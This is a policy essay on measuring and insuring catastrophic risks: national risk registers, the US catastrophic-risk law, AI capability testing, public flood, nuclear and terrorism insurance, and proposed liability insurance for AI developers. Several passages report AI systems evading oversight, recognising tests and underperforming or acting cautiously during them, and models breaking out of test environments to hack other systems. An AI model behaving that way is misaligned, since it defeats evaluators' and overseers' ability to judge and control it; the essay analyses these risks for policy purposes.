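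The AI entry is accordingly broad, covering biased decisions, job losses, fraud and an arms race between countries. It also links frontier AI to two acute risks, cyberattacks and attacks with biological or other unconventional weapons. Departments responsible for acute risks must show how chronic risks such as AI make them worse. The score for a cyberattack therefore already includes some of the danger from AI, but the published score doesn't show how much.

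This works tolerably when AI helps people do things they were already trying to do. It works less well for loss of control, in which an AI system evades human oversight. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), referred instead to a separate AI risk register, kept by the science department, that includes them. The answer did not give their likelihood or impact.

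An older rule for the classified assessment helps explain why loss of control fits it badly. According to a document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally qualified if there was evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of the event in the next year, or credible evidence that attackers had both the intent and the capability to cause it. Loss of control has no past disasters from which to estimate a frequency, and it may have no human attacker whose intent an intelligence agency could assess.

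The government's planning has since moved towards treating AI as an acute risk too. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on responding to major incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. It warned that such an incident could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. An incident like this would meet the register's definition of an acute risk. Giving it a scenario and a score, even one with very wide error bars, would at least make a department write down what it expects to happen.

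### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The UK register covers the next two to five years. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 set a 30-year horizon for events that could seriously set back or end civilisation worldwide.

PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* (2026), a summary of the law, describes two main duties. The first is for the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA to coordinate a risk assessment with other federal bodies, including the intelligence agencies. The assessment must estimate the cumulative risk over 30 years, examine each threat separately and state the limits of the analysis. The threats include severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and deliberate or accidental harm from new technologies. The first report was due within a year, with another every ten years. The second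 duty is to produce an annex to federal emergency plans for catastrophic incidents, so that the assessment affects how the government would respond.

Over a 30-year mortgage, a hazard with a 0.1% chance of occurring each year has about a 3% chance of occurring at least once. This conversion is of limited use for AI, because there is little reason to think the yearly chance will stay the same.

Homeland Security and FEMA asked RAND, a research organisation, to analyse AI and five other hazards. RAND (2024) summarised existing knowledge about each and found that overall global catastrophic risk had been rising in recent years and would probably rise further in the coming decade, though not because of supervolcanoes or asteroids.

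The AI chapter covers how AI might contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of economic or government systems. It also covers "global human disempowerment", in which people lose their influence over the future. Like the UK analysis, it mostly treats AI as something that could make other disasters more likely or more severe.

A review of existing knowledge can support a judgement that a risk is growing, but it is much harder to derive a 30-year probability from one. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from craters and telescope surveys, but nobody has a count of past AI catastrophes, and expert opinion cannot make up for that completely. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) used a Delphi study, a more structured way of collecting expert opinion, to ask 24 American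 specialists which policies would best reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe. In a Delphi study, experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. This stops the most outspoken expert from dominating, but all 24 can still be wrong in the same direction.

There is little public sign that the 2022 law has changed federal planning. PolicyRisk says the government had not released a comprehensive version of its first report by April 2026. Since RAND's study is public, this presumably refers to Homeland Security's own documents, parts of which may be classified. PolicyRisk also says the Trump administration has shifted its attention towards terrorism, illegal immigration and drug trafficking. Ten years between reports is reasonable for supervolcanoes but too long for AI, since a 2024 judgement about AI will be very old by 2034.

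### Testing a model before release

Capability evaluations are the nearest thing to a hazard map for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical specialists for this work. In October, the AI minister told Parliament that they were testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

Testers need access to an AI model before they can assess it. AISI gets some models before their release, and Narayan described weeks of talks with developers and the US government to "retain" that access. FEMA doesn't need a similar agreement to study a flood.

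Testers can also have different levels of access to a model. Some may only be able to send it requests on the developer's computers, as a customer would. They learn more from a version without the usual safeguards, since a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of helping. Some tests require the model's weights. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal to expand the American testing centre, notes that the government would then have to host the model on its own computers, which must be secure enough to resist foreign spies. It cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough. Developers use far more for training, so security is a harder requirement to meet than computing power.

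Evaluators then run several kinds of test. The simplest is a set of questions with known answers, for example on handling dangerous viruses. In a more realistic test, the model gets a computer and a goal, such as breaking into a practice network, and the evaluators record how far it gets. They can also have one group of volunteers attempt a task with the model's help and another without it, then compare the results. In separate tests, evaluators try to get around the developer's safeguards.

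The result is usually a success rate, which evaluators can compare with those of earlier models or human experts. This rate can mislead when the number of attempts is small. For example, a model that can break into a practice network 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts in a test. An attacker who could run the same model 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once.

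### Where the comparison with a flood map fails

Even a precise success rate describes only the hazard. Suppose a test shows that a model can exploit a certain flaw in hospital software. The damage depends on how many hospitals run that software (exposure) and how many of them have neither fixed the flaw nor kept a backup system (vulnerability). AISI could measure the model perfectly without learning either number. A flood map, by comparison, shows which houses are exposed, though not how strong they are.

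An evaluation also goes out of date faster than a flood map. After the test, the developer may update the model, and users may connect it to new tools, find better ways of instructing it, or retrain it if the weights are public. These changes can raise its abilities above the tested level. Attackers can also keep trying for as long as the model is available, while testers have only a few weeks, so a model's poor performance in a test is weak evidence that nobody will ever get it to do better.

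Unlike a river, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave more cautiously than it does in ordinary use, or perform worse than it could. Volkswagen's diesel cars set a precedent, with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A model could show a similar gap without being programmed to cheat, because it may have learned from its training data what tests look like and how a well-behaved model responds to them. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but they can't easily prove that a model hasn't recognised them as tests.

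The results of AI tests may also be secret. A June 2026 executive order told US security agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. When a model crosses a classified threshold, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to the model before any outside organisation receives it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

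Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models to pass a published test, and a detailed report of a successful attack might help someone repeat it. But flood maps improve partly because towns can examine them and submit better data during the appeal period. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres check the government's tests. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. The checks would take extra time, but they would provide an independent review without publishing the dangerous parts.

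### Filling the gaps

Governments can fill some of these gaps with other kinds of evidence. The most direct remedy for an out-of-date test is to keep testing after release and to monitor how people use the model. Monitoring also helps detect models that behave differently when they recognize a test, just as regulators can measure a car's exhaust on the road. It works best when the developer runs the model on its own computers, because nobody can monitor every copy of a model whose weights are public. Monitoring also raises questions about users' privacy.

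Incidents are evidence of hazard, exposure and vulnerability together, because each one involves a real system failing in real conditions. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that, according to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry in November. One such case is little evidence of how often these attacks happen. A steady record would be more useful, especially if it included near misses, which are more common than disasters. Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how to identify and report near misses, and some American states have passed incident reporting laws. Any rise in reports will need careful interpretation, since it may only mean that more people have started reporting.

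Agencies can measure vulnerability without waiting for an attack by testing defences. In two pilot programmes that Narayan described, British officials used frontier AI to look for weaknesses in government software. They found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories (collections of a program's files) across 18 departments, or about 2.5 per repository. This work is useful whatever it shows about the models, because attackers can't use a flaw once it is fixed.

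But the figure doesn't show how serious the flaws were or how many remain. Two teams could roughly estimate the number remaining by searching the same code separately. If each finds 100 flaws and 50 are on both lists, the total is probably about 200, so about 50 are still undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same difficult flaws, which is likely if they use the same AI model.

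None of these methods yields anything like FEMA's 1% line, so testers also need to state how much they don't know. AISI did so in a letter to Burnham in late November 2026, writing that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by a member of Parliament, records the prime minister reading out another passage, in which AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that how far this would go was "highly uncertain". A hospital can't base an emergency plan on such a statement, but it gives ministers a reason not to treat a good test result as proof that a model is safe.

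## Public insurance for floods, nuclear accidents and terrorism

An insurer needs to estimate a risk before it can set a price. Private insurers have at times refused to sell enough cover for floods, reactor accidents and terrorism because they concluded that they couldn't estimate the risk or couldn't survive the worst case. Congress responded differently each time. The federal government insures homes against floods itself. It makes reactor owners insure one another. For terrorism, it requires private insurers to offer cover and promises to pay part of the largest claims.

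### Floods: the government as insurer

Private insurers mostly stopped offering flood cover after the Mississippi flood of 1927, because floods damage many properties at once and the people most eager to buy cover live on low ground. In 1968 Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program, which took over the risk. Leader's Edge's *P&C Government Affairs Update* (2026) explains that private companies service most of the policies and FEMA reimburses them. A homeowner's policy may therefore carry a private company's name, but the federal programme collects the premiums and pays the claims. When the money runs out, FEMA borrows from the Treasury.

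The National Flood Insurance Program has close to 4.5 million policies providing almost $1.3 trillion of cover, according to *National Flood Insurance Program Could Lapse (Again) This Week* (Simpson, 2026). For a house, it pays at most $250,000 for the building and $100,000 for the contents.

Only communities that enforce FEMA's building rules can join the programme, and those rules mostly apply to new construction. Congress gave older buildings a discount because it did not want to punish people who had built before any flood map existed, and because high prices might have kept whole towns from joining. Owners of these buildings typically paid less than half of what their risk justified. Congress assumed the discounts would gradually disappear as people replaced old houses, but many of those houses are still standing. FEMA also let many owners keep their old rate when a new map put them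 in a riskier zone. In 2017 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation, found that the programme's expected costs exceeded its income by about $1.4 billion a year.

Some houses flood repeatedly. GAO told Congress in 2004 that properties with two or more claims above $1,000 made up about 1% of those insured but had accounted for about 38% of claim costs since 1978. A private insurer would raise the price steeply or refuse to renew. FEMA has to keep insuring eligible owners, and they have to elevate an old house only when damage reaches half its value. A house could therefore lose 40% of its value in each of five floods and cost the programme twice what it is worth without its owner ever having to elevate it, unless the community counts damage cumulatively.

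Until 2005 the programme could usually repay what it borrowed. Hurricane Katrina and two other storms that year left it about $17 billion in debt. Hurricanes Sandy and Harvey added more, and in October 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion. After FEMA borrowed another $2 billion in early 2025, largely to pay claims from Hurricane Helene, it owed the Treasury about $22.5 billion. At an illustrative interest rate of 3%, interest on that debt would cost about $675 million a year, or $150 per policy.

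CBO's estimate is better evidence than the debt that premiums were too low, because it concerned the average year, and an insurer that loses money on average will never pay off its loans. The debt alone could have come from a terrible year, which any insurer of correlated losses will have sooner or later. Borrowing after such a year is a reasonable alternative to holding tens of billions of dollars in reserve.

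### Risk Rating 2.0

FEMA's main response was a new pricing method, Risk Rating 2.0, which it applied to new policies from October 2021 and to renewals from April 2022. The old price depended mostly on a building's flood zone and its height relative to the base flood. The new price is based on models that estimate the expected loss at each address from its distance to water, several types of flooding (including heavy rain) and the cost of rebuilding. Accounting for rebuilding costs matters because owners of cheap houses had been paying too much compared with owners of expensive ones.

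About 23% of policyholders saw their premium fall in the first year. Most of the others will eventually have to pay more, but federal law limits increases to 18% a year for most primary homes. GAO calculated in 2023 that the median premium, $689 at the end of 2022, would have to reach $1,288 to match the risk, which takes four increases at that limit. About 9% of policyholders needed their premium to more than quadruple, which takes at least nine increases. GAO estimated the total shortfall during the transition at about $27 billion.

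Charging a correct price can also lead people to go without insurance. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that FEMA expected to have a million fewer policyholders by the end of the decade. The programme had about 5 million policies when the reform began and has lost half a million since, roughly in line with that forecast. This decline is weak evidence about the effect of price, though, because the number of policies had been falling for a decade before the reform and some customers have moved to private flood insurers.

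Whatever the cause, most people at risk of flooding are uninsured. Insurance Business' *Flood insurance is vanishing where the water is rising fastest* (2026) reports that properties at severe risk outnumber federal policies by more than three to one, and that the gap is widest in poorer inland communities. According to Walton (2026), in *Federal Water Tap, October 5, 2026*, GAO now recommends that Congress require more at-risk homes to have flood insurance. A wider requirement would increase coverage but would also force some people to buy policies they can't afford. Congress could subsidize those households based on their income. Everyone else, including anyone thinking of building next door, would still see the full price, whereas the old discounts went to buildings whether or not their owners were poor.

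### A programme on short extensions

The flood programme's last long-term authorisation expired in September 2017, and Congress has passed more than 35 short extensions since. It lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 during a government shutdown. Congress renewed it retroactively, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *NFIP reauthorization included in spending bill* (2025) notes. It lapsed again for two days in February 2026. The latest extension, which Congress attached to a spending measure in September, runs to 11 December 2026.

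During a lapse, FEMA can't issue new policies. Existing ones stay in force until they expire, and FEMA can pay claims as long as it has money. But its borrowing limit would fall from more than $30 billion to $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Congressional Research Service details potential impacts of National Flood Insurance Program lapse* (2025). A big hurricane during a lapse could therefore leave insured people waiting for Congress to act before their claims are paid. Lapses more routinely harm house sales, since many buyers can't get a mortgage without flood insurance. The National Association of Realtors, whose members earn commissions on those sales, estimates that a lapse can disrupt about 1,300 sales a day.

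Members of both parties want a longer authorisation, but Simpson reports that they have not agreed on the details. One House bill would reauthorise the programme for five years, tighten the limit on premium increases and increase spending on flood mitigation. The tighter limit would protect current policyholders but slow the move to premiums that match the risk.

### Reactor accidents: owners who insure one another

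In the 1950s private insurers offered at most $60 million of liability cover for a reactor, and equipment manufacturers were unwilling to build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped total liability at $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government cover with retrospective premiums, payments that every member of an industry pool owes only after one member has an accident.

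The owner of a large reactor site has to carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors in the United States pay the rest in equal shares, up to about $158 million per reactor. They can owe a further 5% if claims and legal costs exceed that limit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to adjust the $158 million for inflation every five years and last did so in 2023. In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act, which set up this system, by 40 years to the end of 2065.

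The table shows the division for three illustrative accidents, assuming 95 reactors in the pool.

| Damage | Private insurance | Industry pool | Share per reactor | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | None | None | None |
| $10 billion | $0.5 billion | $9.5 billion | $100 million | None |
| $100 billion | $0.5 billion | $15.8 billion | $166 million | $83.7 billion |

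In the $10 billion case, a company with ten reactors would owe $1 billion for an accident at another company's plant. The law limits each reactor's payments to about $25 million a year, so the pool could collect only about $2.3 billion a year. Collecting the full sum would take more than four years, while evacuated families would need money within days.

Victims get some advantages in return for the cap. After a serious accident, the owner gives up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The insurance also covers suppliers and contractors, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault. If damages exceed the cap, the Act commits Congress only to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary. That might mean full compensation from taxpayers or very little.

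Americans have rarely needed the scheme. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer, and nobody has had to pay a retrospective premium. But the third row of the table is plausible. Tepco, which owned the Fukushima plant, has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, which is over $60 billion even at the yen's weak exchange rates in recent years.

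### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because it gives reactor owners free protection against the worst accidents. If an owner had to buy insurance for the last $83.7 billion in the table, nuclear electricity would cost more, and the owner would have a stronger reason to spend money on reducing the risk of such an accident.

Economists mostly accept that the Price-Anderson liability limit subsidizes nuclear power, but they disagree widely about the size of the subsidy. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the limits Congress set in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) recalculated it as about $2.3 million. In 2008, the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of the electricity.

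The estimates differ so much because they depend on the chance of an accident that has never happened in the United States. If the $100 billion accident has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per reactor per year, the expected cost of the uncovered part is about $84,000 per reactor per year. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the cost is about $840,000. The median estimate in the American risk assessments described earlier is about 50 core damage accidents per million reactor-years. If one in ten of those accidents released enough radioactivity to do $100 billion of harm, the subsidy would be about $420,000, close to CBO's figure. But those estimates may well be too low, and an insurer would charge several times the expected loss for such an uncertain risk.

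The subsidy is also smaller than it looks because a company can't pay more than it owns, even if its liability is unlimited. Without Price-Anderson, an owner with $10 billion of assets would go bankrupt after an accident that caused $100 billion in damage, and victims would compete with its other creditors. Many reactors belong to subsidiaries with little other property. The Price-Anderson pool gives victims a claim on the whole industry, which is probably worth more to them than unlimited liability for one insolvent company.

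Defenders of the Act also argue that shared liability makes reactor owners police one another, since each may have to pay for a competitor's accident. The industry created a system for doing this after Three Mile Island. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the owners fund, sends teams of experienced staff to inspect and grade each plant, and chief executives hear how their plants compare. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees 1994) describes how this worked at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where the NRC found operators asleep in the control room in 1987. INPO pressed the board of the company that owned the plant for changes, and the company's top executives left.

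Retrospective premiums probably don't deserve much of the credit. When the owners founded INPO in 1979, each reactor's maximum payment was only $5 million. The owners had much more to fear from the public reaction to a second accident, which could have closed every plant in the country. Even today the expected payment is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of electricity a plant sells each year. If 95 reactors each had a 5 in 1,000,000 chance per year of an accident that used up the pool, the expected payment per reactor would be about $75,000 a year.

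Retrospective premiums also do little to reward owners for being careful, because the owner at fault pays the same share as everyone else. The first layer rewards care better, because private insurers inspect plants and adjust premiums. Even if the pool has little effect on safety, it raises far more money than private insurers would offer, without a government fund.

### Terrorism: insurers first, then the government

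Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, most commercial property policies covered terrorism without a separate charge. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 prices, and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) bore about two-thirds of it. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Lenders often won't finance a large building without terrorism cover, so Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002.

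The Federal Insurance Office, the Treasury office that helps run the federal terrorism insurance scheme, describes how the scheme works in its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers must offer terrorism cover in most types of commercial policy, on much the same terms as their cover for other losses. They set the price, within state rules, and customers can usually decline the cover.

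The government pays part of an insurer's losses from an attack only if the Treasury secretary certifies it as an act of terrorism. The act has to be dangerous or violent, do damage in the United States and form part of an effort to coerce the public or the government. The industry's insured losses from certified acts also have to reach $200 million in the year, and the individual insurer's losses have to exceed its deductible, which is 20% of the premiums it earned in the eligible types of insurance the year before. The government then pays 80% of the losses above the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest.

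Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion of eligible premiums last year and a certified attack costs it $700 million.

| Part of the claim | Insurer pays | Government pays |
|---|---|---|
| Deductible: first $200 million | $200 million | None |
| Remaining $500 million | $100 million | $400 million |
| Total | $300 million | $400 million |

The government charges no premium in advance. Instead, when total losses are moderate, as here, the Treasury has to recover 140% of what it paid, or $560 million, through a surcharge on all eligible commercial policies, including those of businesses that declined terrorism cover. If the surcharge were spread over one year's premiums for the whole market, about $327 billion, it would add about $17 to a $10,000 premium. Like a retrospective premium, it spreads one loss over the whole market after the event, but the Treasury pays first, so victims don't have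 to wait for the collections.

In a larger disaster, the loan becomes a subsidy. The law stops all payments once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year. If a loss of that size were spread across insurers in proportion to their premiums, they would pay about $72 billion and the government about $28 billion. Because insurers would have paid more than a threshold of $58.7 billion, the Treasury could choose whether to recover its share. In practice, an attack would hit some insurers much harder than others, so more of them would far exceed their deductibles and the government would pay more.

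Each year the Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary attack. The 2026 exercise combined physical and cyber attacks on data centres in Ashburn, Virginia. Losses, excluding those of small insurers, came to about $14.6 billion. The government would pay about $4.8 billion of this and then recover it. Almost 90% of the losses came from the cyber attack, which made cloud services fail for customers elsewhere. A similar attack by criminals seeking only a ransom might not qualify, because the law requires an intent to coerce the public or the government.

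### Does the terrorism scheme work?

No attack has ever triggered a payment. Insurers, excluding those that companies own to cover themselves, earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums between 2003 and 2025. That is only weak evidence that they overcharged, because two decades without a large attack is little basis for estimating a risk that could cause a $59 billion loss in one morning. The cover is cheap for most customers. When insurers charge for it within a broader policy, it makes up less than 3% of the premium, and about three in ten insurers charge nothing for it.

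Whether businesses can get terrorism cover is a better test of the scheme, and about 75% of eligible policies include some. The Treasury concludes that the scheme keeps terrorism insurance available and that private insurers still couldn't carry the risk alone. Nearly all the companies and trade groups that commented agreed, but most of them gain from free federal reinsurance. Earlier renewals provide stronger evidence. When Congress left one renewal until the law's final year, some insurers wrote clauses that would cancel terrorism cover if the law expired. The scheme has done least for the attacks that could cause the largest losses. Insurers can exclude nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks from many policies, and reinsurance for these attacks is scarce even with the scheme.

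The scheme was due to expire at the end of 2027, and Congress has acted a year early. The House passed its own bill in June 2026 by 373 votes to 15 (Recamara, 2026, *Senate committee clears TRIA extension as brokers flag market uncertainty*). The bill would also have given the Treasury secretary 30 days to announce a review of an attack and normally 90 more to decide (Congressional Record, 2026). Its sponsor argued that without deadlines, nobody can know how long they will wait to learn whether the government will pay.

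When introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) changed only the dates and had no such deadlines. The Senate passed it without objection in September, and the House accepted it on 8 December, as Hemenway (2026) reports in *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*. It needs the president's signature to extend the scheme to the end of 2034.

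Congress renewed the terrorism insurance scheme easily, while it has kept flood insurance going with extensions of a few months. Banks, builders and insurers all wanted the same terrorism bill. The House version was even projected to reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion, presumably because the surcharges bring in more than the government pays out. To pass a flood bill, Congress has to decide how much more millions of voters will pay.

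### New Zealand: insurance that pays for research

New Zealand combines disaster insurance with the study of hazards. Its Natural Hazards Commission, called the Earthquake Commission until 2024, covers homes against earthquakes, landslides, volcanic eruptions, geothermal activity and tsunamis. Anyone who buys private fire insurance for a house gets the public cover automatically and pays a levy with the premium. When the present law took effect in July 2024, the levy was 16 cents per NZ$100 of cover, up to NZ$480 a year before tax. The commission pays the first NZ$300,000 of damage to a house, plus some damage to land, and the private insurer pays the rest.

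In New Zealand, earthquake cover comes with house insurance, which mortgage lenders require, so the great majority of homes have it. In California, where owners buy it separately, only a small minority do. High participation solves the problem that only people in danger want to buy, but one earthquake can still damage many homes at once, and New Zealand relies on reinsurers and a government guarantee to cover such losses. The Earthquake Commission had a fund of about NZ$6 billion before the Canterbury earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, and the claims used it up.

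Part of the levy pays for science. The commission has funded GeoNet, the national network of earthquake, volcano and tsunami sensors, since 2001, and it gives grants to university researchers. It also helped pay for a 2022 revision of the national earthquake model, which raised the expected shaking in most of the country. An insurer has an interest in such work because better building standards mean fewer claims. The levy is also a more dependable source of research money than the yearly budget votes that fund FEMA's mappers.

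The weakness is that the research doesn't affect what homeowners pay. They pay the same levy for the same cover whether their house is on solid ground or on soil that turns to liquid in an earthquake. After the Canterbury earthquakes, the government offered to buy about 8,000 properties in and around Christchurch, most of them on land too damaged to rebuild on economically. Scientists had known for years that some of this ground was vulnerable, but councils had allowed houses there. Research reduces losses only when councils, builders or buyers act on it, and a flat levy gives them no incentive to do so.

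### When public insurance encourages people to build in danger

Flood insurance creates moral hazard when premiums are set below the risk, because owners then save less by protecting their homes. If a house has a 5% yearly chance of a flood that does $80,000 of damage, the expected loss is $4,000 a year. Raising the house on piers would cost $60,000 and cut the expected loss to $500. An owner whose premium matches the risk would save $3,500 a year and recover the cost in about 17 years. An owner paying a discounted premium of $1,600 would save only $1,100 a year and need about 55 years to recover it. The discount also makes it more attractive to build on neighboring lots.

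*Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets* (Hudson, Botzen and colleagues, 2017) found that insured households in Germany and the United States did not take fewer precautions than uninsured ones. One reason may be that cautious people both buy insurance and move their valuables upstairs. Insured owners also still have something to lose, because a policy doesn't cover the misery of being flooded. But studies that compare the two groups look mainly at people who already have a house, so they don't show whether insurance influenced where those houses were built.

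Some evidence on location points the other way. In *Does the National Flood Insurance Program Drive Migration to Higher Risk Areas?*, Peralta and Scott (2024) used differences in when communities joined the programme to estimate its effect. They found that it raised the population of riskier places by several per cent compared with safer ones. A 1982 GAO review had concluded that flood insurance had only a marginal effect on floodplain development, but Peralta and Scott had better data.

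The largest effect comes from places where the government withdrew its support. In 1982 Congress barred federal flood insurance, along with most federal spending on roads and disaster rebuilding, from certain undeveloped stretches of the coast. People could still build there at their own expense. *Removing Development Incentives in Risky Areas Promotes Climate Adaptation* (Druckenmiller, Liao et al., 2024) compared these areas with similar land nearby. Development was roughly 80% less dense, and flood claims fell even though some of the building moved next door. Congress removed several kinds of support at once, so the loss of insurance probably explains only part of the difference. The policy also applied to undeveloped land, so it hurt few existing owners.

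Building rules can offset some of this. FEMA says buildings that meet its standards suffer about 80% less flood damage a year than those that don't. Part of that gap may come from other differences between newer and older houses, but raising a floor above the water plainly helps. FEMA also cuts premiums by up to 45% in communities that go beyond its minimum standards, for example by preserving open land along a river. The lower premiums let local officials show voters a benefit from prevention, which they usually can't do.

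Insurance and building rules can increase a town's total flood losses by encouraging construction on the floodplain, even if each new house is safer. Suppose a floodplain has 100 old houses, each with an expected loss of $1,000 a year, and these policies together encourage builders to add 500 houses with an expected loss of $200 each. Each new house is much safer than the old ones, but the town's expected yearly loss doubles from $100,000 to $200,000. Burby calls this the "safe development paradox". The average loss may also understate the risk to the new residents, because a flood higher than the design level can reach all 500 houses at once.

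The nuclear and terrorism schemes are less exposed to moral hazard than flood insurance. The owner of an office tower can add guards and barriers but has little influence over whether terrorists attack the city. A reactor owner has a lot of control over the danger, but the NRC sets the safety rules, inspects the plant and can shut it down, and an accident would destroy a plant worth billions of dollars, which liability insurance doesn't replace. With flood insurance, by contrast, the buyer chooses the location, the price has long been too low, and the official who enforces the building rules works for a town that wants new houses.

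## Insurance and liability for AI disasters

The NRC can shut a reactor whose owner neglects safety. No federal statute gives an agency comparable power over AI developers, and several legal scholars have proposed that courts and insurers provide some of the oversight. Courts would make a developer pay for the harm its models cause, and the law would require the developer to insure against that liability. The insurer would then inspect the developer, charge higher premiums if its work was careless, and refuse to cover the worst risks.

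### Why liability alone is too weak

A lawsuit can't recover more than the defendant owns. If a hypothetical developer has $100 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. But the developer's expected liability is at most $1 billion a year, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $100 billion.

Suppose a safety programme costing $3 billion a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would save the public an average of $5 billion a year but the developer only $500 million, so a developer that cared only about money wouldn't pay for it.

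In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) adds that the most successful developers are probably the ones that most underestimate the danger. A developer that believes its chance of disaster is 0.1% will expect to lose only $100 million a year and spend accordingly.

### Insurers as inspectors

Trout proposes a remedy based on the rules for nuclear power. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers might define these by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure or the target, such as a power grid. The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so nobody else could be sued. It would also be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance for it.

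Bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a cap on liability helps them less than it seems to. Trout would set the cap well above what a developer owns, and suggests that raising it far beyond a figure such as $200 billion would mostly make developers scale back their work rather than take more care. The table applies a $200 billion policy to the developer above.

| Arrangement | Expected cost to the developer per year | Saving from halving the risk |
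|---|---|---|
| Developer pays for all harm | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Liability without insurance | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $200 billion policy, priced at the expected loss | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| $200 billion policy, priced at three times the expected loss | $6 billion | $3 billion |

Insurers usually charge extra for a risk they are unsure about. A developer would have to pay this extra charge, which would bring its costs closer to the harm it might do. In the last row, the $3 billion safety programme only just pays for itself.

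This works only if the insurer notices the safety programme and cuts the premium. If the premium stays the same, the developer saves nothing by being careful, so it has less incentive to be careful than it would without insurance. The proposal therefore depends on how well insurers can inspect safety programmes.

Trout concedes that insurers often do a poor job of reducing risk. Inspections are expensive, and an insurer that pays for safety research can't stop its competitors from using the results. Strict safety demands can also drive customers away. But Trout expects catastrophic AI cover to be different, because the risk is so large that insurers would have to pool their money. A single pool would have no competitors to copy its research or take its customers. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells liability cover to reactor owners, sends engineers to inspect plants and make recommendations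 to the owners. A separate insurer, owned jointly by the utilities, requires its members to join INPO, the industry's inspection body.

Insurance contributed more to INPO's success through that membership rule than through retrospective premiums. Still, INPO helped force out executives at Peach Bottom partly by sharing its unheeded warnings with the NRC. The nuclear record is good evidence that private inspectors can help a regulator that can close a plant, but much weaker evidence of how they would do without one. Trout suggests that insurers might be more effective than public institutions are now, but doesn't claim that they can fully replace regulation.

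A pool with captive customers could also overcharge them or inspect them lazily. And if insurance is compulsory, refusing to insure a company amounts to closing it, without the hearings and appeals that an agency has to offer. Trout suggests regulating the premiums or letting developers set up their own mutual insurer. A mutual may transfer poorly from nuclear power to AI. When INPO began, most American utilities had regional monopolies and lost little by showing one another their plants, whereas AI developers compete directly and guard their methods.

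### Who would have to pay

An insurer can't price liability until the law settles who is liable, and for what. The draft SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) would settle part of this. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). For example, a company could sue a developer it had never dealt with if that developer's AI agent broke into the company's network.

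Unintended actions by AI models are already a concern. When the sponsors published an outline of the bill in November, Representative Sara Jacobs complained of models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Liability is also easiest to assign in these cases, because no human attacker stands between the developer and the victim. A clause about unintended actions seems to fit less well when a criminal deliberately uses a model to attack a hospital, because the model then does what its user intended.

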